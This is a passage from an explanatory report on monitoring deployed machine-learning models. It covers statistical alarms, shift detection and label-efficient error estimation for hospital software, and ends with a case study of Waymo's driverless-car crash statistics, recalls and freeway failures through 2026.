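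The choice of training data also matters. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study in which repeated updates increased false positives while the AUROC looked stable. In that study, retraining on the full history worked better than retraining on recent data alone. *High Time for Pathology AI* advises hospitals to find the cause of a decline before they retrain. For example, if a new scanner is causing false flags, retraining on reports influenced by those flags could make the problem worse.

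### Random samples read blind

For haemorrhage software, the most direct remedy is to have radiologists reread a random sample of scans without seeing the flag or the original report. If they do this after the normal reading, it won't delay anyone's care. The hospital should also decide in advance how to contact patients whose bleeds the original report missed.

The sample has to include unflagged scans, which means radiologists have to reread many more scans. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 scans in three months and the product flags 500. Radiologists reread 200 of the flagged scans and confirm a bleed in 150, which suggests 375 correct flags in total. They also reread 500 of the 9,500 unflagged scans and find 3 bleeds, which suggests 57 missed bleeds in total. The estimated sensitivity is 375 / (375 + 57), or 87%. But with only 3 misses in the sample, the true number of missed bleeds could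 plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 167, so the sensitivity could be as low as 69% or as high as 97%.

The hospital can narrow this range without more work by rereading a larger share of the scans where a missed bleed is likely. These are unflagged scans whose reports mention a bleed and scans where at least one Stanford submodel disagreed with the product. Scans with such a disagreement contained 78% of the missed bleeds in the test. Each reread scan is then weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. If radiologists reread one in two of the suspicious scans and one in 50 of the rest, each missed bleed they find counts as 2 in the first group and 50 in the second. The hospital still has to sample scans on which every model agrees, because only those can reveal errors that all the models share. Statistical methods can also combine these few careful labels with many automatic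 ones.

The sample should follow the current mix of patients. Kore and colleagues warn that a fixed sampling plan can hide a decline in performance when the population changes. If a model's error rate is 8% for men and 20% for women, a sample of 90 men and 10 women gives an overall rate of 9.2%. If the hospital's patients become 90% women, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but a sample with the old proportions would still give 9.2%.

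When treatment prevents an event, the patient's record correctly shows that it did not happen, so blind reading cannot reveal what would have happened without treatment. To estimate the risk without alerts, a hospital needs comparable patients whose doctors received none. It can keep the data from a silent run before launch, or introduce the alerts one ward at a time in random order. Withholding alerts once the hospital knows they save lives would be much harder to justify.

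## Statistical alarms: detecting a rise in errors without constant false alarms

A hospital can estimate its software's error rate every day by rereading a random sample of scans, but some estimates will be high by chance. If it runs a standard statistical test each day at the 5% level, it has a 5% chance of a false alarm on any day when the true error rate hasn't changed. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 such days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

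Pooling the data from all days doesn't solve the problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a standard confidence bound designed to be wrong 10% of the time. It met that target when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they recalculated it after each new observation, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%.

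The hospital could make each test stricter. If it plans 30 checks and runs each at the 0.17% level, the chance of any false alarm stays below 5%. But the hospital then has to know the number of checks in advance, and it will miss more real problems. When the checks use pooled data, the correction is also stricter than necessary because it doesn't account for the overlap between consecutive results.

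### Tests on the inputs

Many monitoring systems test the inputs, which requires no labels. A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. The PSI does a similar job for one input at a time, but an image has thousands of values, so *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) reduced each image to a few numbers before testing.

The best method used the classifier's own outputs, a probability for each of ten classes. For each class, the researchers compared the probabilities for old and new images with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They ran each of the ten tests at the 0.5% level to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. The table gives the share of simulated shifts detected in photographs and handwritten digits.

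| | 100 new images | 1,000 new images | 10,000 new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Small shifts | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Large shifts | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| Shifts affecting 10% of images | 25% | 54% | 66% |

Some of the detected shifts did no harm. In one experiment, the old images showed objects from one side and the new images from the other. The test detected the difference, but the classifier remained just as accurate. The test also detected a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, although researchers had assumed the split was random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, which doesn't affect accuracy either.

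Errors can also rise while the inputs stay the same, as under concept shift. An input alarm is therefore a reason to check some labels. Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to tell new images from old ones, then labelling those it most confidently identifies as new. They needed to label only 0.1% to 1% of the images to judge whether a shift was harmful. This check is better for finding a problem than for measuring it, because accuracy on the most unusual images can be much lower than on all new images.

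### Why accuracy cannot be estimated from inputs alone

No method can estimate a model's accuracy on unlabelled data without assuming something about how the data changed. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves this, and a small example shows why. Suppose a model calls patients ill whenever a blood test is positive. In the old data, 500 of 1,000 patients are ill. The test is positive for 450 of the ill patients and 150 of the healthy ones, so the model is right 80% of the time. Later, only 360 of 1,000 patients test positive.

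Under covariate shift, patients with a given test result have the same risk of illness as before. Of the 360 patients who test positive, 75% are ill, and of the 640 who test negative, 87.5% are healthy, so the model is right for 270 + 560 patients, or 83%. Under prevalence shift, the test still detects 90% of ill patients and is still wrongly positive for 30% of healthy ones. This produces 360 positive results only if 100 patients are ill, and the model is then right for 90 + 630 patients, or 72%. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, and under concept shift the accuracy could be almost anything.

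Estimators based on a model's confidence in effect assume covariate shift. In the example, a model calibrated on the old data is 75% confident when the test is positive and 87.5% confident when it is negative. Its average confidence on the new data is 83%, which matches its accuracy under covariate shift but is 11 points too high under prevalence shift.

Average thresholded confidence, proposed by Garg and colleagues, estimates a model's accuracy on new cases using a confidence threshold set on labelled data. If the model is right in 90% of the labelled cases and its confidence exceeds 0.7 in 90% of them, the threshold is 0.7. If only 82% of new cases exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 82%. The method assumes that the share of cases above the threshold still matches the share of correct answers. It fails if the model becomes confidently wrong, as a tumour detector might on an unfamiliar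 stain, and it works poorly on subpopulations missing from the training data.

Other methods rely on explicit assumptions. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) detects changes without labels by assuming that only the prevalence of each class changes. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model to predict the first model's errors, then tracks the share of new cases with a high predicted error. This method can limit false alarms if cases wrongly given a high predicted error don't become more common.

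Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on US census data from 2014 to 2018. They trained a model in each state to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then applied it to the other states. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. The detection rate was low partly because the researchers counted any rise in error as harmful, however small. The method also can't detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, because the predicted errors would stay the same.

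### A running bet against the model

With labels, a hospital can measure errors directly, and a betting method lets it check them as often as it likes. Suppose the hospital accepts an error rate of up to 5%. It starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on each labelled case that the true rate is higher. The money doubles if the model is wrong and shrinks to 94.7% of its previous amount if the model is right. At an error rate of exactly 5%, the bet is fair, because 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 1. At lower error rates, the hospital loses money on average.

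The hospital raises an alarm if its money ever reaches a set level, 1/δ. Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm. If the error rate is acceptable and Mₜ is the money after t cases, then

P(Mₜ ≥ 1/δ at any time t) ≤ δ

If many hospitals play this game with acceptable models and stop when they reach $20, their average holding can't rise above the $1 they started with, because the game is fair at best. If more than one in 20 reached $20, the average would be above $1. So a hospital that sounds the alarm at $20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if it checks after every case for years.

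After 100 labelled cases with 5 errors, the hospital has $0.19. With 10 errors it has $7.89, which is some evidence of a rise in the error rate but not enough for an alarm. With 12 errors it has $35, so it has raised the alarm.

The number of labelled cases needed to detect a real problem is roughly

cases ≈ ln(1/δ) / D, with D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]

Here p₀ is the highest acceptable error rate and p₁ is the true one. With p₀ at 5%, the formula gives the following numbers.

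| True error rate | Cases needed with a 5% limit on false alarms | Cases needed with a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 796 | 1,223 |
| 10% | 145 | 223 |
| 20% | 21 | 33 |

These figures apply only if the hospital chooses the best stakes for the true error rate, which it doesn't know. The example's stakes are best for a rate of 10%. At 7% they are too high, and the money would slowly shrink in a typical run, although a few lucky runs would still raise the average. In practice, a monitoring program adjusts the stakes as it goes, and the guarantee still holds if the program sets each stake before it receives the next label.

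### Control charts for long-term use

A running bet reacts slowly if a model works well for a long time before it fails. After 1,000 cases with an error rate of 5%, the hospital in the example would typically have less than a millionth of a dollar. If the error rate then rose to 10%, the hospital would need about 950 more cases to reach $20, instead of 145.

The cumulative sum chart (CUSUM), a standard tool in factory quality control, avoids this by never letting the money fall below $1. It tracks the logarithm of the money:

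Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + gₜ)

where gₜ is ln 2 after an error and ln 0.947 after a correct result. The chart raises an alarm when Cₜ reaches a set level. Because the hospital keeps topping up its money, Ville's inequality no longer applies, and the chart will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. Its users therefore choose a balance between the average time to a false alarm and the average delay in detecting a real change.

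Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a result from 1971 that helps with this choice. If a monitor starts a new test at every case, each with a chance δ of ever raising a false alarm, the first false alarm comes after at least 1/δ cases on average. A CUSUM chart with these bets is equivalent to such a series of tests. The next table applies the result to a hospital that labels 100 cases a day.

| Alarm level | Average time to a false alarm | Approximate delay if errors rise from 5% to 10% |
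|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | At least 10 days | 330 cases |
| $36,500 | At least 1 year | 510 cases |
| $365,000 | At least 10 years | 620 cases |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 110 cases, or roughly one day, to the detection delay. The size of the rise in errors affects the delay much more. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) applies change detection to harmful shifts, and there too the expected delay is shorter when a model's loss rises more.

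A running bet works well for a limited period after a launch or update, when a hospital wants a firm limit on the chance of any false alarm. A control chart is better for years of routine use.

### Alarms only for harmful shifts

The examples so far treat the acceptable error rate as known, but a developer usually estimates it from a test set. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for the uncertainty in that estimate and for a loss that the user is willing to tolerate. Their method raises an alarm when

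Lₜ > U + ε

U is an upper confidence bound on the error rate before release, and ε is the tolerated increase. Lₜ is a lower confidence bound on the average error rate since release, valid at every time t simultaneously. If U has a 2.5% chance of being too low and Lₜ has a 2.5% chance of ever being too high, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This limit holds for any kind of distribution shift, including gradual drift.

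A small test set makes the alarm less sensitive. Suppose a model has an error rate of 5% on 1,000 test cases and the hospital tolerates a rise of 2 points. Hoeffding's inequality, a simple way to calculate U, adds 4.3 points to the 5%, so Lₜ must exceed 11.3% before the alarm goes off. With 10,000 test cases, the threshold falls to 8.4%. Bounds that account for how much the losses vary can be tighter. In one of the paper's simulations with 1,000 test cases, they added about 2.5 points.

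The researchers also trained a network on clean handwritten digits and tested whether its error rate rose by more than 10 points on altered ones. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag across them didn't consistently set off the alarm, but moving them slightly within the image did, even though that looks to a person like the least harmful of the three changes. A monitor based on how different the images look could therefore have raised alarms for the wrong changes.

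The longer the method runs, the more slowly it detects a rise in errors, because it tracks the average error rate since release. If a model has an error rate of 5% for 10,000 cases and then 10%, the average takes almost 6,700 more cases to reach 7%. A hospital can restart the average every few months, but each restart adds to the overall chance of a false alarm.

### Combining a few labels with an automatic judge

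Labels are often too expensive to collect for every case. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) supplements the available labels with an automatic judge, a second model that estimates whether the monitored model is right. For haemorrhage software, the judge could be the Ensembled Monitoring Model.

Suppose the judge finds errors in 4% of 10,000 unlabelled cases. In 200 labelled cases, the true error rate is 7%, but the judge reports 5%. The judge's figure is therefore 2 points too low on the labelled cases. Adding these 2 points to its result on the unlabelled cases gives a corrected estimate of 6%. In general,

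estimate = labelled error rate + η × (judge's rate on unlabelled cases − judge's rate on labelled cases)

where η controls how much the estimate relies on the judge. With η = 1, the example gives 7% + (4% − 5%) = 6%. With η = 0, the estimate uses only the labels.

A good judge makes the estimate more precise. The 200 labelled cases include 14 errors, and the judge flags 10 of the 200 cases as errors. If all 10 are real errors, the standard error of the corrected estimate is about 1.0 percentage point, compared with 1.8 for the labels alone. Without the judge, the hospital would need about three times as many labels for the same precision. If only 5 of the 10 are real errors, the standard error is 1.9 points, so the judge doesn't help.

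Zhang and colleagues therefore choose η from earlier data, giving less weight to a judge whose results agree poorly with the labels. The estimate stays unbiased however bad the judge is, provided that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population. Hospitals that label only suspicious cases would break this condition unless they weighted those cases correctly. Zhang and colleagues then apply the same alarm rule as Podkopaev and Ramdas, with the same kind of limit on false alarms.

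In the experiments, each step provided one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. An image classifier received increasingly noisy photographs, and its average error passed the tolerated limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method that used only labels raised one at about step 800. A method that used no labels raised no alarm.

The researchers also monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model that answered questions on medicine, common sense and other subjects. They introduced harder questions from step 200, and the average error passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with the judge and 530 with labels alone. Of the five language models tested as the judge, better ones gave earlier alarms, from step 509 on average with the weakest to step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. The alarm therefore came about 170 steps after the error passed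 the limit with GPT-4.1, compared with 250 with labels alone.

These gains are smaller than the drop in standard error in the example might suggest, partly because relying on a judge widens the range of values each estimate can take, which loosens the confidence bounds. The delays are also long, even though most of the experiments allowed up to a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. A stricter limit would have made every method slower.

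### Reproducing a data fault on old cases

A hospital or firm can't tell from an alarm what to repair. Several faults may affect the data at once, and labels that could help distinguish them may take weeks to arrive. Leest and colleagues' method, counterfactual model testing, estimates the effect of each fault by reproducing it in old cases with known outcomes.

Suppose a database fault has left age missing from 60% of current customer records, and the software fills each gap with a default value of 33. To estimate the model's current performance, an analyst can set age to 33 in 60% of the old records, for which outcomes are known. The analyst then gives more weight to old customers whose country and activity resemble those of current customers, to account for changes in the population. Comparing the model's predictions on these records with the known outcomes gives the estimate. Repeating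 the test with the original ages shows how much fixing the fault would help.

The method requires the firm to record how it produced each input, such as whether a database lookup succeeded or how old a stored value was. Leest and colleagues tested the method by adding faults to real data sets. The table shows the average error of the method's accuracy estimates, in percentage points, for models that predict customer departures and loan defaults.

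| | Departures, missing data | Departures, outdated data | Defaults, missing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 13.5 | 12.6 | 6.7 |
| Reweight old cases to match current inputs | 4.9 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Reproduce the fault only | 12.3 | 12.7 | 5.6 |
| Reproduce the fault and adjust for the population | 3.0 | 3.8 | 1.5 |

The combined method has the smallest error in each column, although most of the improvement in these cases comes from adjusting for the population. It was not always best on other measures. For the F1 score of the loan model with missing data, assuming no change gave a slightly smaller error.

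The researchers also simulated 12 weeks of monitoring for the music-service model, with five faults and labels that arrived after 37 days. In week 6, a failed lookup affected many records, but repairing it would have helped little, and correcting a change in how the system recorded payment methods would have helped more. In week 9, the method correctly identified an error in currency units as the most important fault. Without the adjustment for the population, it would have wrongly estimated that fixing the units made the model slightly worse.

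However, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of customers who left almost doubled. Neither the added faults nor the reproduced conditions accounted for the fall. The main experiments also assumed that engineers had already identified each fault correctly. The method is therefore useful for deciding what to repair first, but a firm still needs labels to detect problems that its records don't explain.

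### Choosing the tolerance, the false-alarm rate and the number of labels

The tolerated loss should reflect the harm errors do, so a hospital can track the expected cost described earlier, counting a missed bleed as 1 and a needless flag as, say, 1/9. The methods above need a loss with a known maximum for each case, which here is 1. AUROC doesn't fit directly because it compares pairs of cases rather than scoring each case separately.

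The higher the error rate the hospital accepts, the more labelled cases it needs to detect a rise to a given level. If it accepts 5% and limits false alarms to 5%, it needs about 145 labelled cases to detect an error rate of 10%. If it accepts 7%, it needs about 490. The hospital should therefore set the highest error rate it can accept and the rate it must detect quickly far enough apart to distinguish them with the labels it can obtain.

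The right false-alarm rate depends on what happens after an alarm. If staff respond by rereading 200 more scans, one false alarm a year adds little work. If they switch the software off, false alarms should be much rarer. A hospital can set two alarm thresholds, a low one for collecting more labels and a high one for restricting use. If it monitors five patient groups with a separate betting-based test for each, it can limit the chance of a false alarm to 1% per group, which keeps the chance of a false alarm in any group at or below 5%. Each group then needs its own labels.

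The number of labels to buy depends on how many errors a faster alarm would prevent. Suppose a hospital uses software to process 200 scans a day. The hospital accepts an error rate of 7% and wants to detect a rise from 5% to 10%, which would cause 10 extra errors a day. Its CUSUM chart averages at least a year between false alarms. With labels for 20 randomly chosen scans a day, the chart takes about 72 days to detect the rise, and the software makes about 720 extra errors in that time. Using 50 such labels a day reduces this to about 32 days and 320 extra errors.

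The additional 30 labels a day come to 10,950 a year. If such a rise happens once a year, they prevent about 400 errors, or one for every 27 labels. They are then worth paying for if preventing an error is worth more than the cost of rereading 27 scans. If the rise happens only once in ten years, preventing one error requires rereading about 270 scans.

This calculation assumes that someone can supply the labels quickly, as a radiologist can by rereading a scan the same day. For a lender, tracking more loans would shorten only the time between the first complete labels and the alarm.

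## Waymo's driverless cars: a low crash rate and repeated failures in rare conditions

A company that runs driverless cars learns of a crash almost at once, while a lender may wait a year for a default. But serious crashes are rare, and many dangerous errors don't cause one. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, leads the US market for driverless taxis. By its own figures, its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, averaged over ordinary city driving. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) nevertheless banned them from freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The ban concerns what the cars do when they meet closed lanes and police on a freeway.

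### How Waymo measures its crash rate

By Waymo's count, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and the San Francisco and Atlanta areas. The crash data come from reports that operators must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. To calculate a crash rate, Waymo divides the number of its vehicles involved in crashes of a given severity, whoever was at fault, by the miles driven.

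Waymo bases its human benchmark on police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where its cars operate. The benchmark includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo's cars use, excluding freeways. Dense districts have more crashes, so Waymo weights each district by its share of Waymo's miles. The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so dividing crashes by the miles of all vehicles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

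| Worst outcome for anyone in the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row is based on about 3 crashes, compared with 58 predicted by the benchmark. With so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval for Waymo's long-run average extends up to 8.8 crashes, which would still be an 85% reduction.

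NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes between human drivers go unreported to police, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for the other two outcomes, so it probably understates those reductions.

The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Most of that spread comes from the benchmark for human drivers, which varies between cities from 1.95 to 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's rate varies only from 0.52 to 0.86. An error in a city's benchmark would therefore change that city's result considerably.

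The remaining injury crashes also differ in type from those of human drivers. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, against an expected 404, but 88 rear-end injury crashes, against an expected 169. The Waymo car was probably the one in front in most of the rear-end crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined the more severe rear-end crashes of driverless cars from several companies and found that they hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them. Jang notes that this ratio would make the cars look safer than they are if they brake abruptly and so cause others to hit them.

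### Independent checks and gaps in the comparison

In 2025, Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles, using the same methods. According to Jang, the study also found the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research institute, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars and human drivers for 2021 to 2024. For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers read 736 crash reports from several companies, which had to report even scrapes, and judged that an ordinary driver would have called the police about only 22% of the crashes. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

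The second figure is close to Waymo's 82%, which is good evidence that Waymo's choices about which crashes to count did not produce the result. Both studies depend on mileage data that Waymo supplies voluntarily. They differ on San Francisco, where IIHS found a reduction of only 35%. IIHS included minor crashes, and Waymo (2025) argues that California police records miss many crashes without injuries, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are. That can't be the whole explanation, because IIHS found a 71% reduction in Los Angeles, where police records have the same problem.

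Another criticism is that a driverless car often has nobody inside to injure. In Jang's data, 28% of driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human crashes. Among driverless crashes with a passenger aboard, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82%. This shows that empty cars can't explain most of the reduction in the crash rate.

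Leaving out freeways matters more. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison, so none of these results shows how its cars compare with human drivers there. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that one of the company's engineering directors said at the time that freeway collisions are more severe and that construction and police activity can differ from those on city streets. The benchmark also can't account for the time of day, and it covers no city with much snow.

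### How many miles rare events need

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a certain kind of event. If the true rate is r per mile, the chance of seeing none is approximately e^(−rn). The highest rate that still gives this result a 5% chance satisfies e^(−rn) = 0.05, so

95% upper bound on the rate = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

So n has to be at least 3 divided by the human rate to show that a fleet is no worse than human drivers. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this to deaths. At the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet has to drive about 275 million miles without a death. The other rows of the table use Waymo's benchmark.

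| Event | Human rate per million miles | Event-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

Waymo's total is close to the required 275 million miles, but that requirement assumes no deaths. A single death raises it to about 435 million miles. Measuring a fleet's death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Waymo says it has not driven enough to draw a conclusion about deaths.

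These calculations also assume that the risk stays constant. Waymo drove roughly 3.5 to 4 million miles a week in the first half of 2026, so it would take almost a year and a half to drive 275 million miles. A software version that stays in use for six weeks covers little more than 20 million. If no serious injuries occur over that distance, it is enough to show that the version causes no more of them than human drivers do, but it is far too short to show the same for deaths.

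### Why new software and new cities weaken the evidence

Waymo's published crash rates pool data from every software version it has used. The company argues that splitting the data by version would leave too few miles in each part, and that studies of other safety technology, such as automatic braking, even pool data from different manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the total effect on road safety so far, but less suitable for predicting the risk of the next version.

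Insurers face this problem when they set a price for a fleet in a new place. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, adapts a standard insurance method to it. The insurer combines a city's own crash rate with the average of all cities, and gives the city's own record a weight of

Z = Nτ² / (Nτ² + 1)

N is the number of crashes in the city, and τ measures how much the logarithm of the crash rate varies between cities. If τ is 0.3, rates typically differ by about 30%. A city with 10 crashes gets a weight of 47%, and one with one crash gets 8%. A new city gets a weight of zero, so its estimate depends entirely on how closely it resembles the others.

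Jang also treats a software release as a sudden change in risk, and allows a release to do better in some cities than in others. Software trained mostly on Phoenix streets might do worse at San Francisco's crowded intersections. In data on 648 Waymo crashes, the four cities' own records received weights of only 12% to 46%. Four cities are also too few to show reliably how much a fifth might differ.

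Waymo's first 100 million miles could not have revealed a fault with school buses, because the fault appeared only with a later software release. In most of the US, drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. NHTSA notes that Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025. On August 20, Waymo introduced a release that changed how the software predicts other road users' behaviour. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software then began to misclassify some Waymo cars waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and an older feature for clearing the way made those cars drive on.

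### Failures and fixes from September 2025 to November 2026

The first known case was on September 22, 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and by November 17 every car had a software fix. By then, police had issued 12 citations for the fault, but it had caused no collisions. Waymo said it believed its cars now handled such situations better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the school district in Austin reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

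Waymo declared a recall in December. A software recall is a formal notice of a defect and its remedy, and it does not require returning the cars to a workshop. The district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at the start and end of the day. Waymo refused, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica, which led NHTSA to open a separate investigation.

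On April 20, an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a Texas road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down, but still drove into it. That day Waymo stopped its cars from using faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo called this an interim remedy and said it was still developing the final one. NHTSA replied that the filing lacked a remedy and required Waymo to submit an amended report.

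The freeway failures began the same month. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the spring failures, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the figures for autumn.

| Date in 2026 | Cars entering closed freeway lanes or zones | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | 6, in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked closures |
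| May 18 | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo left freeways on May 19, began updating the software on June 16 and started to return on June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | 8 | |
| November 9 | 3 | California's ban on November 11, then a national pause and a second recall |

In Phoenix, the cars drove past ramp-closure signs. In the Bay Area, they drove between cones, either because the software did not recognise the construction zone or because it prioritised avoiding another hazard. The June update improved recognition of construction zones, changed the software's priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in one.

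In early November, three Waymo cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. The DMV said these incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective action taken after May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The DMV's order bars Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on freeways until it shows that its corrections work. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in other states too, but city streets are unaffected.

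On November 19 Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. One concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had completed the software update for this recall on November 6. The other recall concerns closed freeway lanes, and as of November 30 the only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

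It is also unclear whether the school-bus fix worked. NHTSA announced an inquiry into it on November 9 because most of the reported violations came after Waymo had finished installing it. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, in The Straits Times, includes Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a car is cited only if an officer or a camera catches it. Waymo's own monitoring found the first known violation, which did not lead to a citation.

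### Why crash rates missed the closed lanes

None of the 24 freeway entries caused a collision, so they add nothing to the crash rate, and a few collisions would hardly have changed it. If one entry in 20 injured someone, 24 entries would add about one injury crash to the 183 already in Waymo's figures through June. There is also no freeway benchmark to compare that crash with. As with worst-subgroup performance, the average over all miles hides the conditions in which the cars do badly.

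A leading indicator can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. For closed lanes, the obvious indicator is the share of closures on a car's route that the car enters. The same approach works for the other failures.

| Condition | Error to count | Opportunities to count |
|---|---|---|
| Closed freeway lane | The car enters the closure | Closures on the car's route |
| Stopped school bus | The car passes or moves off too early | Stopped buses the car meets |
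| Flooded road | The car drives into water it can't safely cross | Flooded lanes on the route |
| Officer directing traffic | The car moves against a signal | Intersections with manual control |

Waymo found the school-bus fault this way, when its engineers investigated a rise in how often its cars passed stopped buses. They identified the cause within about six weeks of the first known case, without waiting for a collision.

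Counting the opportunities for failure is harder. If the software fails to recognise a construction zone, the car's log may contain neither the error nor the closure. A company can compare routes with road agencies' closure records and have people review randomly chosen video, including video from trips on which the software reported nothing unusual. For the same reason, hospitals have to reread brain scans that software did not flag.

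Errors also come in clusters. The 13 entries before the June recall happened on only three dates, because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place. They therefore provide less information than 13 independent entries would. One safeguard would be to close a location to the whole fleet as soon as one car makes an error there, which might have prevented some of the seven entries on May 18.

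Regulators lack most of these counts. In October 2025 NHTSA knew of one school-bus incident and inferred from the fleet's two million miles a week that there had probably been others. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS concludes that the reporting system can't support continuous monitoring as fleets grow. Since June 2025, companies have had to report a minor crash only if the damage exceeds $1,000, only one vehicle is involved, or their own car did the striking. This change removed a possible early sign of problems. Human drivers report under different rules, so Waymo stopped comparing its rate of minor crashes with theirs.

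### Whether repeated recalls are a good sign

Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* quotes a Waymo statement that calls the recalls "standard steps" in validating and refining its technology. Waymo's responses partly support this. It restricted driving on the day of the flood and stopped using freeways the day after its cars entered closed lanes in May. It can also update every car within two weeks, which a maker of privately owned cars could hardly do. A company that looked less carefully for faults would find fewer and issue fewer recalls, so the number of recalls is a poor measure of danger.

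The regulators object that similar errors recurred after Waymo's fixes. The DMV cites repeated entries into zones where people and equipment are present, and NHTSA wants to know what caused the school-bus incidents reported since the remedy, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Good monitoring explains why Waymo finds faults quickly, but not why similar ones came back.

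The published numbers don't show whether the June fix helped, because they leave out how many closures the cars encountered. There were 13 entries in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18 and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. If the cars encountered five times as many closures in autumn, the fix worked quite well, but if they encountered the same number, it achieved little. The later entries may also have had a different cause. Waymo should supply the missing figure because it is asking to put cars back among road workers, so the DMV has the better case on freeways. Waymo's record on city streets is no argument against the ban, which doesn't stop the service there.

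### Restricting operating conditions

A restriction takes effect faster than a repair. It leaves the model unchanged and narrows the conditions in which the company claims good performance.

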